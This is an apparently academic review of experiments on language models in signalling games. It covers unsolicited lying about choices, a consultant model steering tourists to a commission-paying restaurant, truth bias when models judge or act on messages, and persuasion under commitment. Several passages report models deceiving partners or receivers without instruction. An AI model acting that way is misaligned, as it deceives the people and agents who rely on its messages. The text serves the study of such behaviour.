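In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) gave 18 models a reason to lie but no instruction to lie. In their main game, a version of Matching Pennies, the model earned 20 points if its choice matched its partner's and nothing otherwise. The partner earned 20 if the choices differed. The model chose first, in private, then wrote a message to the partner, who would choose next. A model that had chosen A could win by convincing the partner that it had chosen B.

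The message therefore reported a choice the model had already made. Only the sender knew this choice, as with the state in the Crawford–Sobel game, except that the sender in that game does not choose the state.

Taylor and Bergen prompted each model to earn as many points for itself as possible, without mentioning deception. They ran each condition 144 times per model. They counted a misstatement only when the message named the option the model had not chosen, so vague messages did not count. They did not measure whether the messages fooled anyone.

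Every model misstated its choice in at least one condition. Four changes to the game reduced misstatement significantly in some models:

| Change from the main game | Models that misstated less |
|---|---|
| All payoffs set to zero | 11 of 18 |
| Partner has already chosen | 11 of 18 |
| Reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |
| Stag Hunt payoffs | 4 of 18 |

Taylor and Bergen show each model's rates only in a chart, but we can calculate some of them from the reported test statistics.

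| Model | Main game | Partner has already chosen | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 3% | 10% |
| Magistral Small | 51% | 21% | 3% |

With all payoffs at zero, the first five models misstated their choice in no more than 4 of 144 trials. The second column is the best evidence that incentives matter, because the payoffs are the same as in the main game and only the usefulness of the lie differs.

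Magistral's 51% is close to equilibrium play. The only equilibrium in Matching Pennies is babbling, in which messages reveal nothing about the sender's choice. A model that misstates its choice half the time achieves this. The other five models told the truth often enough for an opponent to exploit. An opponent who believed GPT-4 Turbo's messages would have beaten it in most rounds.

Incentives do not explain all of the false messages. Magistral still misstated its choice in 21% of trials when the partner had already chosen and a lie could not help. In the Stag Hunt, models said "A" and chose B in 244 trials, and said "B" and chose A in 66. B gave the model 10 points whatever the partner did, so falsely saying "A" gained it nothing, and a partner who believed the message would have lost 10 points. This counts against Taylor and Bergen's suggestion that these models were protecting themselves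 by taking the safe option while encouraging the partner to cooperate.

Training for reasoning may make models more responsive to incentives. Magistral, which its developer trained further for reasoning, misstated its choice far more often than Mistral Small. Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests also tended to show larger changes in misstatement between conditions, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of six comparisons. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the comparison included only 17 models and reasoning models also differ in how much training they receive. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier.

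### A commission for bad advice

Pham studied lies about a fact the sender had not chosen. The sender, a restaurant consultant, knows which of two restaurants is authentic. The receiver, a tourist, wants the authentic one, but the other pays the consultant a 20% commission. Four models played the consultant, each against a model from another family. They played with and without an instruction to deceive, and under three conditions: full trust with no shared history, full trust with a record of past consultations, and partial trust with one.

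With the instruction, most models nearly always got the tourist to choose the wrong restaurant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in every condition, while GPT-4o succeeded less often when there was no history or when trust was partial.

Without the instruction, the models' behavior varied much more. Under full trust with a history, three of the four models recommended the wrong restaurant in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. Under partial trust, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B tried to mislead the tourist in at most half of trials, but succeeded in 95–100% of those attempts.

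These success rates depend partly on the receiver, and only GPT-4o and Llama played the tourists. Pham also had the consultant write its strategy before and during the conversation, which may have encouraged it to treat the task as a contest.

In the paper's story, only the commission gives the consultant a reason to mislead. The formal payoffs do not produce this conflict. They assign 1 to the authentic restaurant and 0 to the other, and give the consultant a bias towards higher numbers, so a consultant who followed them would recommend the authentic restaurant.

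### Does talk make repeated play steadier?

Two studies from Northeastern University tested whether messages make models more consistent from round to round. Both used the same four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in ten-round games presented in six framings, such as business or teamwork. In the condition with messages, each model sent one sentence before every choice.

In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma strayed from a smooth curve. Play was steadier with messages in 20 of 24 combinations of model and framing, and significantly steadier in 17. But they compared messages only with silence, so any extra text might have had the same effect. In some networks of 50 agents, each limited to one word, messages made Qwen and Gemma play less steadily.

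In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often a model changed its choice from one round to the next in four games. Communication reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average.

Most of that drop came from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%, usually by alternating between A and B, even in a game where A gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Much of the average effect therefore came from models ending a mechanical alternation rather than from players settling doubts about each other's plans.

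To test whether the messages' content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from the talking condition, keeping the history fixed and changing only the text just before the choice. The dummy text consisted of sentences such as "The sky is blue." The table shows how much each text reduced the expected switching rate, in percentage points, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean more switching.

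| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Model's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dummy text, labelled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Dummy text, labelled as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Message content clearly mattered for Qwen, since a real message from its partner reduced switching by 21 points more than nonsense with the same label. But unrelated text produced more than half the benefit of a real message, and Qwen's own words worked as well as its partner's. For Falcon, a remark about the sky reduced switching as much as a real message did. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message did not reduce switching, so Granite's large improvement in live games must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the history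 they had helped create.

Switching does not show whether a model did what it had announced, but the models did cooperate more when they exchanged messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players chose A, the cooperative move, in 72% of rounds with messages and 42% without, although a player scores more in any single round by breaking a promise to play A. Repetition may explain some of this cooperation, since the models did not know when the game would end.

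### Why models reveal a number but misstate a choice

These lies seem hard to square with the private-number benchmark of Hasani Balyani and colleagues, where receivers could recover almost everything the models knew.

| Setting | Would a lie pay if believed? | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private number | Yes | Varied, from own payoff to honesty | Nearly full revelation |
| Matching Pennies | Yes | Earn own points | 16–51% misstatement in six models |
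| Matching Pennies, partner has already chosen | No | Earn own points | 0–21% in the same models |
| Restaurant advice | Yes | None, or deceive | Up to 85% bad advice without the instruction |
| Four-player Stag Hunt | No | Earn own points | Cooperation rises from 0% |

Whether a lie benefits the liar explains much of the variation in the other rows, but not the first. The models could not gain by exaggerating in the benchmark, but they had no way of knowing that.

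The models exaggerated there, typically by adding the bias to the state, but they did so consistently enough that the receiver could correct for it.

When there are only two options, a false message names the wrong one, so a sender cannot exaggerate slightly. If only some messages are false, the receiver cannot tell which. Suppose a model picks A and B equally often and always names one of them. If it misstates its choice 16% of the time, as GPT-4 Turbo did, the normalised mutual information between its messages and its choices is 0.37. At 28%, the rate for Llama 3.1, it is 0.14. A model that lied every time would score 1, because the receiver could reverse its messages.

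The contrast therefore comes partly from measuring information in one case and literal truth in the other. Models that misstate their choice 16% or 28% of the time still overcommunicate when measured by information, because equilibrium messages in Matching Pennies would reveal nothing about the choice.

Instructions have the most effect when they mention lying directly. Telling models to deceive pushed most of Pham's consultants close to the maximum, and a moral reminder reduced GPT-4 Turbo's misstatements to zero. An instruction to pursue one's own payoff cannot explain the contrast, because the benchmark also included that instruction.

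The difference between reporting a number about the world and announcing one's own move is also not enough to explain when models lie, because the restaurant consultants lied about a fact they had not chosen. None of these experiments changes the subject of the message while keeping the payoffs and the prompt fixed. Matching Pennies would allow a clean test. The experimenter could assign A or B to the sender in half the games and let the sender choose in the rest. If the sender misstates A or B equally often in both halves, then whether it is reporting a fact or its own decision makes no difference.

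## How receivers treat messages: truth bias and its cost

The harm a false or exaggerated message does depends on how the receiver interprets it. A receiver has a *truth bias* if it believes messages more often than the sender's incentives or record warrant. The term comes from research on human lie detection, which finds that people tend to judge too many statements honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reviews meta-analyses in which laypeople do no better than chance at telling lies from honest statements, and professional experience, such as police work, does not significantly help.

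The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this in his truth-default theory as a habit that usually works. Most people are honest most of the time, and a few prolific liars tell many of the lies, so people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as a sign of a hidden goal, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else.

### Warranted trust and sycophancy

Believing most messages is not a bias if most of them are true. If a seller tells the truth 90% of the time, a buyer who believes everything is right 90% of the time, which is hard to beat. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 automated lie detectors. Their average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies, and 83.6% when 90% of the statements were of one kind, either truths or lies. Always guessing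 the more common kind would have been right 90% of the time.

Researchers usually test judges on a set of statements in which half are lies, and call a judge truth-biased if it labels more than half of them honest. A judge that doesn't know how the set was built may reasonably expect fewer lies. *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine's essay on AI, starts from the premise that most information is accurate enough. Whether a high rate of belief is a mistake therefore depends on what the judge could have known about the sender.

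Truth bias also differs from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes truth bias as a tendency to believe by default, and sycophancy as agreement that models learn because training rewards it. If a user asks about a stranger's hotel review without giving an opinion, a model that calls the review honest isn't agreeing with the user. If the user said the review looked fake, a sycophantic model would call it fake, while a truth-biased one might still believe it.

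### Literal and calibrated receivers

Suppose the agent in the house example wants the buyer to bid $12,000 too much, so b is 0.12, and names a figure $12,000 above the right bid. Most of the language-model senders that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested did roughly this. A calibrated buyer subtracts the $12,000, while a literal buyer bids the figure the agent names. The table does not account for the top of the range, where the inflated figure would exceed $500,000.

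| Receiver | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: subtracts 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Literal: believes the number | 0.0144 | 0 |
| In the most informative equilibrium | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Ignores the message | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |

Both buyers do better than in the most informative equilibrium, where the agent reveals only whether the right bid is below or above $426,000. The same is true at any bias that allows an informative equilibrium. With N intervals, the receiver's expected loss is

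1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², and a literal receiver loses only b² to this sender.

Literal belief becomes worse than ignoring the message when b² exceeds 1/12, which happens at a bias of about 0.29. At b = 0.3, the literal buyer overbids by $30,000 every time and loses 0.09. Bidding $450,000 whatever the agent said would lose only 0.0833. (If the buyer cannot bid above $500,000, the cap limits some of the overbidding, and the threshold rises to about 0.33.)

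The literal buyer's loss is limited because exaggerating by b gets the agent exactly the bid it wants, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate more. A sender whose interests oppose the receiver's has no such reason to limit its deception. In Matching Pennies, for example, a receiver who believes a lie loses the round.

That benchmark uses a statistical receiver, so it cannot show whether a language model would take such a sender's messages literally. The evidence on how language models treat messages comes from other tasks.

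### Language models as judges of transcripts

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) used nearly 1,000 judgements to compare people with early language models. People were right 50–53% of the time and judged 59–64% of statements honest, while the models judged 67–99% honest. GPT-4 also did not suspect deception when nobody asked it to assess honesty.

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight newer models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. One prompt asked only whether the writer was lying, and another told the model that half the reviews were deceptive. The table shows three pairs of models, each pair from a single developer, with the reasoning model listed second.

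| Model | Judged honest, neutral prompt | Accuracy | Judged honest, told half are fake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 54.5% | 85.0% | 62.0% |
| o3 | 57.5% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 62.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% | 69.5% | 39.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 54.0% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5% | 52.5% | 74.5% | 56.5% |

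Across all the prompts, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews honest, and the non-reasoning models judged 71% honest. In the DeepSeek pair, however, the reasoning model judged more reviews honest than its counterpart did, so reasoning does not reliably reduce truth bias. Barkett and colleagues say that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people, but 59% is at the bottom of the human range in Markowitz and Hancock's study, which used a wider set of texts.

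When told that half the reviews were fake, every model labelled more of them deceptive, though o3 barely changed. Part of the bias therefore came from an assumption about how common lies are. But accuracy improved only for GPT-4.1 and R1, which had labelled almost every review truthful, and accuracy fell for three other models. The information mostly changed how often the models answered "deceptive", without helping them identify which reviews were fake.

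Across the three prompts, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the genuine reviews but caught only 16% of the fakes. Barkett and colleagues interpret this result as sycophancy, but the prompts gave no user opinion to agree with, so it is evidence only of truth bias. The models may also have seen the reviews in training, because the reviews have been public since 2011.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 700 statements, about half of them lies, from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating, and descriptions of friends. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time and judged statements honest 58.3% of the time, both close to typical human figures.

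Each prompt included the principles of one of seven theories of deception, so the 58.3% does not measure the models' default. The models judged 88.1% of statements honest when the prompt included truth-default theory, but 32.2% when it included a theory that treats uncheckable details as a sign of lying. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. As in the hotel-review study, the prompt strongly affected how often the models believed statements but hardly affected how well they told lies from truths.

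With an even split of lies and truths, these averages imply that the models accepted about 63% of the honest statements and 54% of the lies. Someone who believed everything would be more accurate than the models if more than about 56% of statements were honest.

These tests leave out the information that matters most in a sender–receiver game. The judge sees only the wording and usually does not know what the writer stood to gain or whether they had lied before.

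### Acting on a message

Language models take a sender's motives into account when the motives are obvious. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones an image contained. The second player had a harder image and could revise its guess after seeing a number from the first. That number was either deliberate advice or the first player's real answer, which the second player saw secretly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses less towards advice than towards the real answer. They also moved them less when the players were competing than when they were cooperating.

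When the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number. People moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% of the way toward a real answer. Moving further may have been reasonable for the models, since their first guesses were right only 18–44% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

The models did worse when the speaker's motives were harder to spot. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with those of an ideal listener who weighs a speaker's goodwill and incentives. For short scenarios that stated the speaker's incentive, the correlation was above 0.78 for models without extended reasoning and between 0.32 and 0.72 for reasoning models. For 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, it was below 0.2. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised it substantially.

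A model may also recognise bad advice and follow it anyway. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks such as finding a safe download or choosing the best online listing. An advisor that knew the right answer sent suggestions without revealing whether it was trying to help or mislead. The models solved about 71% of tasks alone. Helpful advice raised their success rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points.

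Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice, so the models could distinguish the two, at least when asked. Robinson and colleagues say the models followed malicious advice because of naive trust. But asking for a rating also prompts a model to examine the advice, so the ratings do not show that the models had already recognized the advice as harmful when they followed it.

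Some trust in an unknown advisor is reasonable, but with gains and losses of this size, having one helps on average only if more than about two thirds of advisors are helpful.

Senders do not necessarily lie more to receivers who trust them more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) finds that, in simulated customer service, agents not instructed to deceive lied 24–25% of the time regardless of the customer's initial trust. Initial trust had far more effect on whether lies succeeded and whether the customer detected them.

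### A lying partner in the Stag Hunt

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) adds a liar to Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player Stag Hunt, where hunting stag earns 10 points if all four players do it and 0 otherwise, and hunting hare always earns 3. Each trial has five rounds of one-word messages and choices, and players can see all earlier messages and choices. In the main condition, one of the models is replaced by a script that sends "stag" every round but always hunts hare.

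The study covers six model families and 720 trials. The table shows how often the other players hunted stag in the first group of models (Mixtral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama).

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Liar always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Liar hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

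With a constant liar, the four players never all hunted stag together. The rules guarantee this, so it isn't evidence of what the models believed. Their individual choices are more informative. Hunting stag is the better choice on average only if a player thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will do the same. Trusting the messages was reasonable in round 1, but from round 2, a player who expected another betrayal should have hunted hare.

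El Mir and colleagues report that the models detected the betrayal within one round, yet about 50% continued to cooperate. That average includes round 1, before any model had seen a betrayal. Over the last four rounds, the average was 38%.

Qwen and Llama made these choices. After the first betrayal in a trial, Mixtral and DeepSeek always hunted hare for the rest of it. The published figures imply that Qwen and Llama still hunted stag about 80% of the time, giving up 3 points each time they did. They earned an average of 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek.

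The payoffs explain why the group could not recover and why switching to hare was sensible, but they do not justify what Qwen and Llama did. Only one player was the liar, so at least one of Mixtral and DeepSeek was always among the other three. This meant that at least one player besides the liar was hunting hare from round 2 onwards, and stag would have earned nothing even if the liar had switched to it.

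Mistaken belief is the most likely explanation. In round 5 of one trial, Qwen acknowledged that a player had hunted hare every time, but took the player's repeated cooperative messages as a possible sign of growing trust. This is truth bias in the strict sense, because Qwen gave the messages more weight than the sender's record. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice, and some models may have hunted stag to encourage the others to return to it. El Mir and colleagues did not include a condition with the same betrayals but no messages, which would show how much the messages mattered.

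Across all the experiments, betrayal came up in 88–92% of the reasoning from Mixtral and Claude Sonnet, but only 16–21% of the reasoning from Qwen and Llama. The models that kept cooperating may have failed to notice betrayals more often than they forgave them.

A model's response to betrayal can also vary with the number of players. GPT-4o, which played in other groups, kept choosing hare in all 27 of its trials with four players, but in only 10 of 27 with five or six.

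### Excessive distrust

Too much suspicion can do as much harm as too little. If the agent in the house example honestly names the right bid and the buyer still subtracts $12,000, the buyer loses 0.0144, exactly what a literal buyer loses to an exaggerating agent. The agent loses 0.0576, because the bid is $24,000 below the one it wanted. Lore and Heydari cite experiments with people in which receivers trusted biased senders too much, and another in which they gave messages too little weight.

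GPT-4o sometimes distrusted its partners in the Stag Hunt before anyone had betrayed it. It hunted hare in the first round of 12 of its 27 four-player trials with a liar. In one of these trials, every player had announced "stag" in some form, but GPT-4o took differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty. Hare was the right choice because one player was lying, but GPT-4o had no evidence of that. With honest partners, hunting hare would have lowered its own score by 7 points and each of the others' by 10.

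El Mir and colleagues also found distrust in groups with no liar. When the researchers told players that they could see only their two neighbours' words, all four players hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same words without telling the players, all four hunted stag in every round. They conclude that the players worried about what they could not see. But the prompt that disclosed the restriction also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the other prompt left out the number of players. These differences in wording may have caused much of the drop, since even when players could see every word, cooperation was 70% with the first kind of prompt and 100% with the second.

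Honest warnings can also fail. In *Four Bridges* (2026), an informed agent can warn the others about a "death room". At least one uninformed agent entered it in 94% of runs. Except in runs classed as "Disclosed", the rate was about the same whether the informed agent behaved honestly or deceptively. One possible reason is that the uninformed agents distrusted honest warnings.

Making a receiver more suspicious helps it reject bad advice but also makes it reject more good advice. When Robinson and colleagues added a warning to the prompt saying that the advice might be manipulative, performance rose by 18.1 points with malicious advice but fell by 15.6 points with helpful advice. Given these effects, the warning improves average performance only if more than about 46% of advisors are malicious.

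Robinson and colleagues also built a system that rates each suggestion separately and keeps the advisor's words away from the model that chooses an action. This recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, but gave up 17.2 of the 19.9 gained from helpful advice. By these averages, the models performed almost as if they had no advisor, although Robinson and colleagues describe the system as largely retaining the benefits of good advice.

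## Persuasion by senders who commit to a signalling rule

The senders in the earlier experiments could choose each message after learning the state. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender instead commits to a signalling rule before the state arises and tells the receiver the rule. The rule sets the probability of each message in each state, and it determines the message once the state arises. A sender who commits in this way can influence a perfectly rational receiver far more than cheap talk allows.

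### The prosecutor and the judge

Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants correct verdicts, so they convict when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge acquits everyone if they learn nothing more, and convicts the guilty 30% if the prosecutor always reports the truth.

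The prosecutor can do better with a rule that accuses every guilty defendant and a fraction ε of the innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after an accusation is

P(guilty | accused) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7ε)

This stays at or above 0.5 as long as ε is no more than 3/7. At that limit, 100 defendants divide as follows:

| | Accused | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

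Half of the accused are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. (At exactly 50% the judge is indifferent, but the prosecutor can settle the matter by accusing slightly fewer innocent people.)

No rule can secure more convictions. Messages only sort the same 100 defendants into groups, so the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty must average 0.3 across all 100, a condition called *Bayes plausibility*. If the judge convicts a share p of defendants, and believes each of them is guilty with probability at least 0.5, the average belief is at least 0.5p. Since that average is 0.3, p cannot exceed 0.6.

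The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information.

### Why the rule fails without commitment

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides commitment into three parts. The sender chooses a signalling rule before the game starts, honestly tells the receiver what the rule is, and then follows it.

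Suppose the prosecutor does the first two but can ignore the rule later. When the rule requires clearing an innocent defendant, doing so earns the prosecutor 0, while an accusation earns 1 if the judge still trusts accusations. The prosecutor therefore accuses every innocent defendant. Accusations then give the judge no information about guilt, so the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty stays at 30%, and convictions fall from 60 to 0.

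Cheap talk produces no convictions in any equilibrium, whatever code the prosecutor uses. The prosecutor always sends whichever message is most likely to produce a conviction, so every message in use must be equally likely to produce one. If that likelihood were above zero, the judge's belief in guilt would be at least 50% after every message, and the average belief could not equal the 30% prior.

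In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor chooses an investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, and the findings determine what the judge learns. A published grading policy can similarly bind a school. A sender who will meet many receivers may also keep to a rule to protect its reputation.

### Training a sender to persuade

When there are few states and actions, linear programming can find the best rule. Each message becomes a recommendation, and the rule must meet an *obedience constraint*, which means the receiver must do at least as well by following each recommendation as by taking any other action. For the judge, the average gain from convicting accused defendants instead of acquitting them is 0.3 − 0.7ε, which must not be negative. The program maximises the prosecutor's payoff, 0.3 + 0.7ε, subject to this constraint.

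The same problem is harder for a reinforcement learner. Its payoff rises steadily as it accuses more innocent people, then drops from 0.6 to 0 just past the limit. A learner that treats the judge's response as fixed does not account for this drop, so it keeps accusing more people until it passes the limit. Calvano and colleagues' sender made the same kind of mistake when it kept exaggerating.

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) addressed this in multi-step games where only the sender sees the full state. Its signalling gradient estimates how changing the rule affects the sender's payoff, including the effect of the receiver's reaction. Its extended obedience constraints keep the receiver willing to act on the messages, without requiring each message to stand for one particular action.

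Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that training of this kind resembles commitment, because each side learns the other's strategy over a long interaction. This is only partly true, because a trained network follows a fixed rule between updates but the next update can change that rule.

### Solving the game in written language

Li and colleagues then extended the prosecutor's problem to free text. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, play both sides in three games. In the first, a prosecutor writes a complaint for a judge. In the second, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and a company decides whom to hire. In the third, police announce which roads they will patrol.

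Searching over every possible letter would be hopeless, so the method searches over short instructions about style, such as a positive tone. It works in a loop:

1. Each side starts with a small set of style instructions.
2. The models play with different pairs of instructions, which gives an estimated payoff for each pair.
3. A solver finds an equilibrium in which each side mixes the instructions it has.
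4. A language model proposes a new instruction for each side that should do better against the other's mix.
5. The loop repeats until neither side finds anything new.

Li and colleagues state that this procedure returns an approximate equilibrium. They report that it reproduces the known solutions of the three games when another model call reduces each text to yes or no, and that results were slightly worse with free text. *Exploitability*, their measure of the remaining gain from deviating, fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of the loop.

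That figure measures exploitability, so it does not show that convictions came within ten percentage points of the optimum. Even the optimal rule is exploitable in the original game, because a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts everyone accused could raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1 by accusing everyone. The solver therefore works on a modified game that penalises the sender for breaking the obedience constraint. The measure also relies on a language model to find the best deviation, which the model can miss.

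The senders always described strong students and guilty defendants accurately, which Li and colleagues partly credit to the model's safety training. A version of Llama without that training did so less reliably. But honesty is also the sender's best strategy in these cases, since the professor wants strong students hired as much as the company does. The version without safety training was therefore also playing the game worse.

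To represent commitment, Li and colleagues copied the sender's style instruction and its probability into the receiver's prompt and told the receiver to use Bayes' rule. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt does follow a fixed rule, in the sense that the probability of each message in each state doesn't change. But the receiver never learns those probabilities, which it needs to apply Bayes' rule. For example, a judge may know that a prosecutor writes in a confident tone without knowing how often that prosecutor accuses the innocent.

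The courtroom game also omits the investigation that bound the prosecutor in the original example, and its prosecutor sees the evidence before writing. In one case, GPS data placed the defendant far from the crime scene, but the prosecutor suggested she might have slipped away from a party.

Removing the commitment text barely changed how often senders lied, but removing the obedience constraint changed it substantially. Li and colleagues suggest that commitment emerges anyway because senders need a reputation. A simpler explanation is that the obedience penalty already constrained the sender as a well-informed judge would.

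In separate tests against a sender that revealed nothing and one that revealed everything, the receiver learned the best response to both. Neither case calls for much calculation, because the receiver can rely on the prior in the first and on the message in the second. Responding to a rule that mixes truth and falsehood is harder.

When the same pair played five rounds and could see the history, the sender was honest at first, then learned to deceive. The receiver retaliated, and the sender ended up lying relatively rarely. The receiver could ignore a rule that was unfavourable to it, which made the game look more like bargaining.

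### Bargaining over the rule

Lin and colleagues developed that idea, arguing that a committed sender has two advantages, knowing the state and making the first offer, that economists usually treat as one. Their main game resembles the recommendation-letter example. A third of students are excellent. The professor earns 1 for every student hired, while the company earns 1 for each excellent hire and loses 1 for each weak one. The professor recommends every excellent student and a fraction η of the weak ones.

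| Weak students recommended (η) | Professor's average payoff | Company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Just under 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |

The total is always 0.67, so choosing a rule means choosing how to divide it, and an equal split requires complete honesty. If only the professor can make offers, the theory predicts the result in the last row. Lin and colleagues predicted that the split would become equal if the two sides took turns making offers. On its turn, the company names a rule and says it will ignore every message unless the professor adopts a rule at least as good for the company.

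Of the four studies that use language models, this one enforces commitment most strictly. The model playing the professor outputs only two probabilities, one for each kind of student. A program then draws the students and sends the messages, so the model cannot depart from those probabilities. The company sees the probabilities and can apply Bayes' rule to them.

Before testing the prediction, Lin and colleagues checked five models on 62 settings with known solutions. The correlation between actual and theoretical payoffs was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3, 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, and at most 0.49 for the other three. The main test used only o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

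That check is weak evidence about persuasion, because 56 of the 62 settings were ordinary bargaining problems. The other six all had the same theoretical answer, 0.67, so a correlation cannot show whether a model's results follow the theory within them. Correlation also misses consistent shortfalls, because a model that always earned half the predicted payoff would still score 1. The table shows what o3 earned in the persuasion settings.

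| Persuasion settings | Theory or prediction | Average payoff of the final proposer |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, six settings | 0.67 | 0.39–0.61 |
| Repeated offers, fixed proposer, three settings | 0.67 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Repeated offers, alternating proposers, three settings | 0.33 | 0.36–0.49 |

In settings where the players met only once, nearly all of the shortfall came from companies that refused the deal. A company loses very little by refusing an offer that is worth almost nothing to it.

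The main test covered only the last six settings in the table. Both models' payoffs correlated with the prediction at about 0.93 or 0.94, but the prediction took only two values, 0.33 and 0.67. The correlation therefore mostly shows that taking turns reduced the final proposer's share, not that the split became equal. In one setting with alternating offers, the average of 0.49 and the spread around it are about what we would see if half the runs ended in an equal split and half gave the proposer nearly everything.

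Lin and colleagues said they used the models as equilibrium solvers, and they prompted them to be rational and self-interested. The two models they selected had already matched game theory in a check on similar problems, and then roughly matched a new prediction from game theory. This gives some support to the reasoning behind the prediction, but because the models were selected for agreeing with theory, it is not evidence of how language models in general behave when they persuade. The three models that failed the check might have bargained quite differently, but Lin and colleagues did not run them on the main test.

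### Persuasion measured by changes of opinion

Most persuasion happens without a known prior or a table of payoffs. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used claims from debate sites and similar sources, for example that children under 16 should be allowed smartphones. The sender always argued for the claim. The receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the gain was the change in that score.

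| Sender | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained to persuade | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.21 |

The larger gains are hard to reconcile with a receiver that updates by Bayes' rule. If the score is the receiver's belief rounded to the nearest point, rounding can lower the first score and raise the last by at most half a point each. Bayes plausibility would then limit the average gain to one point, provided the receiver understood how the sender chose its arguments and had initial beliefs that were right on average. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude both exceeded that limit. Mistral 7B, another receiver, moved by 1.21 points after a single message from the untrained 3B model.

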